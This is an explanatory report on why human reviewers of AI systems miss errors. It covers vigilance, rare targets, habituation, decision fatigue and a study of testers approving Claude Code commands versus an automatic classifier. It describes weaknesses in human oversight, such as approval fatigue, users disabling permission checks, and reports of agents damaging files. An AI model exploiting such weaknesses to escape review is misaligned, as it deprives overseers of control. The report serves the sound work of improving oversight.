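# Reviewer fatigue and inconsistency in human oversight of AI, and how active learning and better questions reduce the load

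## What reviewers of AI systems do and how their errors are counted

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Many AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, also stop partway to ask their users for permission.

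In this report, a reviewer is anyone who approves, checks or labels what an AI system does. The literature calls these people operators, overseers, raters or annotators, depending on the field. Reviewers can tire, stop reading, or answer the same question differently on different days. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a human into a decision process does not by itself produce better decisions.

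### Three reviewing jobs

Some reviewers approve an agent's actions before they run. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, asks for this approval in its manual mode. In an example from its documentation, the agent wants to run the command "npm test". The reviewer sees the command, a note that it runs the test suite, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about this command; yes, and switch to automatic mode; or no. Such a request, which stops the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action, is called an approval prompt. The reviewer is usually also the user who wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons why oversight of agents is hard.

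This job has been shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 2026 new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default sent each action to an automatic classifier, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company defends the change partly with an experiment on how well people approve commands. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Escalation means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system decide it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

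Other reviewers check a finished output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. In their wider scenario, the AI tool reads head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. The radiologist has more context than someone reviewing a single command, but also more to search, and when the tool misses a bleed there is no highlighted region to check.

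The remaining job is to label or compare outputs so that developers can train a model on the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of this type built by the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people compared each pair of AI responses to the same request on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. They also explained their choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the dataset holds over 40,000 comparisons. NVIDIA used them to train reward models, which score the quality of responses so that a language model can be trained further on those scores.

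A wrong approval causes harm when the action runs, and a wrong report when a doctor acts on it. A wrong label has no immediate effect, but it enters the training data and, along with thousands of others, slightly changes how a later model behaves. Often no fact settles which of two answers is better, so developers tend to judge labelling by whether reviewers agree, whereas they would judge approvals by whether the reviewer caught the danger. An approval can also serve as a label. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat a user's approvals as evidence of success and train on them, in which case a tired user's mistaken approval both lets an action through and trains the system to treat it as acceptable.

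### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of counting errors in cases that have a right answer. It grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are bad, is 0.5%. A filter checks every action first so that the reviewer doesn't have to read 1,000 prompts. It flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous actions and about 50 safe ones (5% of 995), so only about 1 in 12 of the flags the reviewer sees is for a dangerous action. Safe actions are so much more common that a small error rate on them fills most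 of the queue. The filter also misses 10% of the dangerous actions, which the reviewer can't catch because they never see them.

Refusing a dangerous action is a hit, allowing one is a miss, and refusing a safe action is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe actions the reviewer refuses.

The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that this impression varies from moment to moment, even for the same action. Dangerous actions give stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a case bad.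 Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A criterion of zero is halfway between the two means. A reviewer with a positive criterion needs more evidence than this midpoint before refusing, and one with a negative criterion needs less.

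The table applies this to the 54 flags for three imaginary reviewers, each with a d′ of about 2. The rates for the balanced and suspicious reviewers come from an example in Wixted about memory, and the trusting reviewer's rates mirror the suspicious reviewer's.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Criterion | Dangerous actions caught, of 4.5 | Safe actions refused, of about 50 | Decisions that are correct |
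|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 0 | 3.8 | 8 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | −1 | 4.4 | 25 | 54% |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | +1 | 2.3 | 1 | 94% |

The trusting reviewer has the highest share of correct decisions but misses half of the dangerous cases. Someone who approved all 54 flags without reading any would still be right 92% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure when dangerous cases are rare. A single accuracy figure also cannot separate a failure to recognise a situation from a reluctance to respond to it, a problem that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes for AI models that must decide whether to act. Counting only hits is no better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that this rewards suspicion, since a person who objects to everything gets full marks.

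Where the criterion ought to sit depends on the base rate and on what each mistake costs. The reviewer does best by refusing an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a safe one, where

β = (safe cases ÷ dangerous cases) × (value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

Among the flags there are about 11 safe actions for each dangerous one. The following figures assume a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and ignore the values of correct decisions. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the reviewer should refuse only on strong evidence, and will catch about 42% of the dangerous flags. If a miss is 11 times as bad, the balanced criterion is best. If it is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should also refuse more than half of the safe flags, which few users would tolerate. Without the filter there would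 be 199 safe actions for each dangerous one, and a reviewer who weighed both errors equally would catch about 1 dangerous action in 20. A person who approves most prompts may therefore be responding sensibly to how rare dangerous actions are, while badly underestimating the harm of a miss.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. "Lenient" here means lenient towards the machine's work, so it corresponds to a high value of c.

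These figures are averages, and results from a real queue vary more. If four of the actions flagged in an afternoon are dangerous, the hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This keeps z finite but doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The table probably also overstates how well reviewers perform, because the safe actions that a filter flags are likely to be the ones that look dangerous.

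### What goes by the name of fatigue

A reviewer can start to miss more for several reasons, though people tend to call all of them tiredness. Workload is the amount a reviewer has to get through in the time available, and too much of it leaves too little time for each case. The vigilance decrement, a classic finding of watch-keeping experiments, is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows. It can set in even when there is almost nothing to do. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a prompt that keeps recurring without consequence, so it depends less on time spent reviewing than on the history of the prompts.

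Approval fatigue, the term most often used about AI agents, is close to habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving after clicking "approve" many times. A high approval rate alone cannot distinguish these people from the trusting reviewer in the table. The trusting reviewer still reads the command and needs strong evidence of danger to refuse it, while someone who has stopped reading refuses dangerous and safe actions at the same low rate and so has a sensitivity of zero.

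Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. It can occur without tiredness, so a radiologist can show it on the first scan of the morning. Decision fatigue is the claim that making decisions worsens later decisions, whatever they are about, and psychologists dispute it. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or within one person. It can also occur without tiredness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), some participants compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and did not always prefer the same answer.

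The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. A rest break shortens a radiologist's time on watch, but it gives them no new reason to doubt a wrong suggestion shown with high confidence.

### Bainbridge's ironies and two families of remedy

The worry is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

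People do both monitoring and taking over badly under these conditions. Bainbridge calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without practice, and because the operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to do this. Operators also take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average.

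A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. It is unclear why human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision should be good enough to overrule the system's. Bainbridge concludes that the operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

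Bainbridge's argument is often summarized as saying that automation leaves people the task they do worst, though Bainbridge does not put it so bluntly. The argument fits a radiologist checking a system that is nearly always right better than it fits a labeller comparing two answers, because the labeller is not waiting for a rare fault. Approval prompts fall somewhere in between. Bainbridge advised installing alarms instead of relying on human attention, and a prompt is a kind of alarm. But Bainbridge also warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse the operator, and a queue in which 11 out of 12 flags are false comes close to that.

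Most proposals for helping reviewers would either reduce the number of questions they must answer or make each question easier. In the example, if a better filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe actions instead of 5%, the queue would shrink from 54 flags to between 14 and 15, and almost a third of them would be dangerous. If the reviewer saw the same 54 flags but clearer evidence raised their d′ from 2 to 3, a balanced reviewer would catch 4.2 of the 4.5 dangerous actions instead of 3.8, and would refuse about 3 safe ones instead of 8.

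Mitchell and colleagues list ways to have AI agents ask reviewers less often and ways to make each judgement easier. An organisation can specify in advance what an agent may do without asking, or let it finish a logical unit of work and present the whole batch for review. It can also direct the reviewer's attention to what matters, or offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. In labelling, the main way to ask less is active learning, in which the model selects the cases that a person should label. Checklists and prepared answers are meant to make each judgement easier.

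Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. A filter that reduces the number of questions by settling the obvious cases can have this effect, because it leaves the reviewer with the ambiguous cases and less routine experience of normal ones.

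## Why detection falls as reviews pile up

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people who catch most problems early in a session catch fewer later. Most of the research covers four: time on watch, the rarity of bad cases, repetition of the same prompt, and decision fatigue. Hardly any of this research involved AI systems. Participants watched clock hands, searched X-ray images, dismissed browser warnings and answered patients' phone calls, so deciding how far each result applies to a queue of AI outputs takes some judgement.

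### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised and published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Participants had to report each skip. Some kept watch for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

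Detection dropped within the first half hour and did not recover while the watch continued. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition* (1993), puts the loss at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that most later research shows the same pattern of a steep early fall followed by a plateau or slower decline. If reviewers of AI outputs follow this pattern, limiting sessions to two hours would not prevent most of the loss.

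The size of the loss is less certain than its shape over time. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies in one plot. For signals that stayed still, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He complained that most researchers gave participants very little practice and didn't measure how well they could detect the signals before the watch began.

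Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. The half-hour break fully restored detection. Other participants kept watch for two hours while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. In a third attempt, Mackworth gave participants a second display, on which an aircraft entered a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals while it was there. This did not improve their detection.

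In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as an interruption. They conclude that interruptions and feedback reduced the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But the call was also an appeal to try harder, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A notice above an approval prompt that tells the reviewer to read carefully resembles the failed briefing more than the call.

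The evidence on feedback has become stronger. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch for a 0 among Ds and backward Ds that flashed up for 40 milliseconds each. The nine-minute task had five blocks, with a ten-second pause between blocks. During each pause, about half the students saw a score for the block they had just finished. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it.

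This result is hard to explain with resource depletion theory, which holds that keeping watch uses up a limited supply of mental capacity that only rest can restore. A score provides no rest, and both groups had the same pauses, yet one group held steady. The result fits better with theories in which people keep their capacity but gradually turn it to something else, such as their own thoughts. However, Robison and colleagues found several earlier experiments in which feedback made no difference. In others, false feedback helped, so part of the benefit may come from renewed interest in the task. Feedback is also hard to give in a real review queue, because usually nobody knows on the day which approvals were mistakes.

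### Sensitivity, criterion or attention

Hits can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion becomes stricter. Researchers have argued about which it is since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a shift in the criterion and Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). In the same year, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed that observers sometimes just stop attending to the display. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to recognise in the data, because someone who looks away for five minutes reports no signals and raises no false alarms. The totals look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

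The criterion may shift because participants start the real task expecting too many signals, since researchers usually begin with a practice period in which signals are common. As participants learn how rare signals are, they lower their rate of reports towards the true rate, a tendency called probability matching. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation.

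The effect can be large. Suppose 1% of cases are bad and a reviewer has a d′ of 2. If the reviewer first flags 20% of the queue, they will catch about 87% of the bad cases. If they later flag only 1%, to match the true rate, they will catch about 32%, even though they can still tell good cases from bad just as well.

The two 1963 experiments also differed in pace, and for a time this seemed to be the explanation. The event rate is the number of events a person has to inspect per minute, whether or not they are signals. Raja Parasuraman compared the published studies in 1979 and found that sensitivity fell only when the event rate was high and the person had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. In an experiment that supported this, listeners heard sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone within a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual.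 Only the listeners who judged loudness at the faster rate lost sensitivity, though the criterion became stricter in every group.

Reviewers also compare against a standard in memory when they check AI outputs without the specification in front of them. Few reviewers read 30 outputs a minute, but someone who clicks through an approval prompt every two seconds is working at that pace.

Later research weakened this rule. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found losses of sensitivity in most conditions, at slow rates as well as fast ones. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many such losses were artifacts of how sensitivity is calculated. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity should lower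 hits and raise false alarms. But if people already make almost no false alarms, that rate has no room to fall, and the two causes look the same.

A reviewer with a true d′ of 3.5 might see 50 good cases in the first half hour and 50 in the second. At first they catch 84% of the bad cases. Then they start to need stronger evidence before flagging a case, and they catch 69%. Their expected number of false alarms falls from 0.3 to less than 0.1, so the record will probably show none in either half hour. With the usual correction for zeros, the measured d′ falls from about 3.3 to 2.8, although the reviewer's ability has not changed.

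Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to press a key when a word named a four-legged creature. One group also saw occasional lures, words for creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion still shifted over time but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this design was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the literature. Klein and Feltmate accept that a low number of false alarms, or spells of inattention, can make sensitivity appear to fall, but consider it unwarranted to conclude that it never actually does.

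Newer experiments avoid the problem by varying the signal's strength. The researchers plot how often people report a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. If people sometimes stop attending, they miss even obvious signals, so the top of the curve drops below 100%. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

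A larger experiment by McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. They tested 356 people at 40 events a minute with visual noise on the screen, conditions chosen to encourage such a loss. They found decisive evidence of a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses. They also reanalysed an earlier study that seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to a badly specified model. On balance, the evidence now favours criterion shifts and lapses, at least for simple visual tasks. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still conclude that no single theory explains the whole decline.

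Reviewing AI outputs mostly means reading, and the decline may be smaller for reading tasks. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings of network activity and judged whether the average was high enough to mean an attack. Over 12 minutes, the hit rate among the 180 participants analysed fell by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but participants also became slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly offset the lapses. However, the task was short, and a fifth of the trials were attacks, a far higher share than most AI reviewers would see.

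Older work supports this. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Pace still seems to matter when the work is more varied. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had people detect targets during a simulated driving task lasting about 12 minutes. Performance worsened over time, but the pattern depended on the measure and on how quickly the targets were presented.

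### When bad cases are rare

A reviewer may miss many bad cases even in a short session because there are so few of them. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as they would if they had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

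The best-known demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner, often in less time than they usually needed to find one. A reviewer who reads AI-written code this way would stop before reaching the faulty line.

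Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and noticed the tool a moment too late. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same option with harder, more realistic baggage images, many of the misses remained. Corrections also don't help much when a reviewer has just approved an action that an AI agent can't undo.

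The effect also appears among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Such a session differs from ordinary clinical work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

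Wolfe and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the rarity of targets changes people's criterion but not their sensitivity. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The effect of practice with frequent targets can also last in vigilance tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test.

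As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to a system whose error rate fell from 10% to 1%. Among 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would at first face 100 errors and miss 16. After the improvement, they would face 10 and miss 3. The improvement is still well worth having, but missed errors fall only about fivefold while total errors fall tenfold.

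### When the same prompt keeps coming back

A reviewer who has habituated to a warning, for instance after dismissing it 50 times, may no longer take it in, even at the start of a session.

Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed this process over time. In a laboratory experiment, they recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and, as the weeks passed, paid less and less heed to warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Warnings that kept changing their appearance lost much less of their effect. This is the strongest evidence for habituation in particular, because people who were merely tired, or who had sensibly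 concluded that the apps were safe, would have no reason to respond better to a new colour or layout.

But people do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a third of the equivalent warnings in Firefox. For warnings about malicious software and fake websites, the figures were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. These figures are snapshots, so they do not measure habituation directly, but they show that the kind of warning and its design make a great difference, and that most users can still heed a warning they take seriously.

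Doctors similarly override most of the alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests that appear in the software they use to prescribe drugs or plan care. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, tested two explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The first was overload, which predicts that clinicians will accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The second was desensitisation, which predicts that their acceptance of a newly introduced alert will start high and then decline.

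Workload made no detectable difference, as clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a third of reminders were such repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although a decline would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

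On this evidence, clinicians may dismiss repeated alerts because the repeats tell them nothing new, which is reasonable and not quite the same as habituation. This is compatible with the phone experiment, because a permission warning looks much the same for every app, while a doctor has reason to treat a first reminder about a new patient differently from a third reminder about a familiar one. The hospital study was observational, and it counted acceptances without establishing whether each override was a mistake. For someone supervising an AI agent, its findings suggest that ten requests for the same permission on the same project may do more damage than ten requests about different things.

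### Decision fatigue

According to the theory of decision fatigue, people who have made many decisions fall back on whatever is easy or safe. The idea became well known largely through Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges preferred to leave things as they were, which meant denying parole.

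Critics soon questioned whether the order of cases was random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed that the share of favourable rulings could fall before a break even if judges never tired. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will fill the last slots with short cases, most of which end in refusal. In simulations this produced a decline, though it may not account for all of the decline observed.

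Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues note in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) that most of the debate was about the size of the effect, which critics thought was exaggerated. Later studies of judges have found evidence on both sides. Researchers have reported similar patterns among doctors, who prescribed more antibiotics later in the day, and financial analysts, who made less accurate forecasts. But in most of these studies, researchers looked for patterns in existing records without saying in advance what they expected, and almost any change over a day can look like fatigue afterwards.

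Andersson and colleagues set out to avoid this. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who speak to callers one after another and rate on a five-point scale how urgently each needs care. They published their hypotheses and methods, and a journal accepted the plan, before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of call. The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

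Their main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same pool, in close to random order. They also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

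Neither prediction held. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one (a Bayes factor of at least 22). In the overlapping shifts, the tired nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, which may have been chance. Before breaks, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. An earlier study at an orthopaedic clinic had found that the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day. The Swedish comparisons were large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half that size.

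A cruder analysis of the same data would have supported the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute the difference to changes over the day in who calls and which clinics are open.

This is the strongest single test of decision fatigue among those described here, but it has limits. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they were, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls. The nurses also had software to guide their questions. Most importantly, the study measured shifts in ratings, not mistakes. If tired nurses had erred equally often in both directions, the average urgency would have stayed the same. Each call also brought a new person with a new problem, which may hold attention better than a column of near-identical approval prompts. The result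 is a reason to look for other causes before blaming a reviewer's late errors on the number of decisions they have made, though it does not prove that reviewers never tire.

### Telling the causes apart in a queue of AI outputs

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of misses.

| Proposed cause | Where misses should concentrate | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Time on watch | After the first 15 to 30 minutes, on every kind of case | A break, or feedback on results |
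| Rare bad cases | Throughout the session, once the reviewer has learned how rare they are | A larger share of bad cases in the queue |
| Habituation | On prompts that resemble many earlier harmless ones | Fewer repeats, or a change of appearance |
| Decision fatigue, if it exists | Late in a shift, after hard decisions of any kind | A rest from making decisions |

Suppose a company has people check 300 AI-written replies to customers every day and finds that they miss more errors in the afternoon. This alone proves little, as the Swedish study shows, because the afternoon's replies may concern harder questions. To learn whether the time of day matters, the company would need to put the replies in random order. It could then check whether detection recovers after a break, as it did in Mackworth's experiment. If reviewers miss just as many errors in the first ten minutes after a break as before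 it, time on watch is probably not the main problem, and more breaks will do little good.

Reviewers who have habituated should still notice an unfamiliar kind of prompt late in the day. Reviewers whose minds have wandered should miss both familiar and unfamiliar cases, including some obvious ones. Reviewers who have adopted a stricter criterion for flagging errors should still catch the obvious errors but let the doubtful ones through. Telling these causes apart requires enough known errors to compare, and if 1% of replies are bad, a queue of 300 replies a day contains only about three.

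Sending reviewers fewer harmless cases would address several causes at once, because it would slow the pace, reduce repetition and make bad cases a larger share of what remains. Asking reviewers to concentrate harder has the least support. It does not change how often bad cases appear or how often the same prompt returns, and in Mackworth's experiment a warning of danger ahead did not improve detection.

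## How well people approve the actions of AI agents

Programmers who supervise AI agents see many prompts, few of them dangerous, and much repetition, the same conditions that made people miss signals in those experiments. Anthropic measured how well they do in a study of 1,053 paid testers. It published the study in August 2026, when it announced that its automatic classifier would become the default in Claude Code.

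The testers did programming work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the routine one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

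| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, people caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. On this evidence, people are a weak backup for a filter. However, these testers also had to review all the routine prompts, and someone who saw only the few cases a filter flagged as uncertain might do better.

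People also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But if the testers had kept to the early rate throughout, they would still have caught only about 180 commands instead of 143, so the decline explains only a small part of the misses. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving commands when they started.

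### What approval rates leave out

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reported 93% in an earlier post. The company sees such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But as the first section explained, someone who reads every prompt and rarely finds a reason to refuse can have the same approval rate. Researchers can tell the two apart by planting a command that they know should be refused.

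The planted commands give the testers' hit rate, but their sensitivity (d′) also depends on how often they refused safe commands, which Anthropic does not report. If they refused 3% of routine prompts, as ordinary users do, their d′ was about 0.8. That is better than guessing, but far below the 2 assumed for the three imaginary reviewers in the first section.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate may not mean that they read plans more carefully. A user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way, and plans probably give users far more to disagree with than single commands do.

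Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

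These settings also affect the approval rate, because a command that a rule lets through never reaches a person and so isn't counted in the 97%, however dangerous it is. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive reviewer could have no basis for refusing it.

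### How far the result reaches

The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who noticed a destructive command could reasonably have thought it would destroy nothing of value.

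Other features of the study would have made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were clearly dangerous, unlike "python3 setup.py". It is difficult to say whether the task was easier or harder than real work overall.

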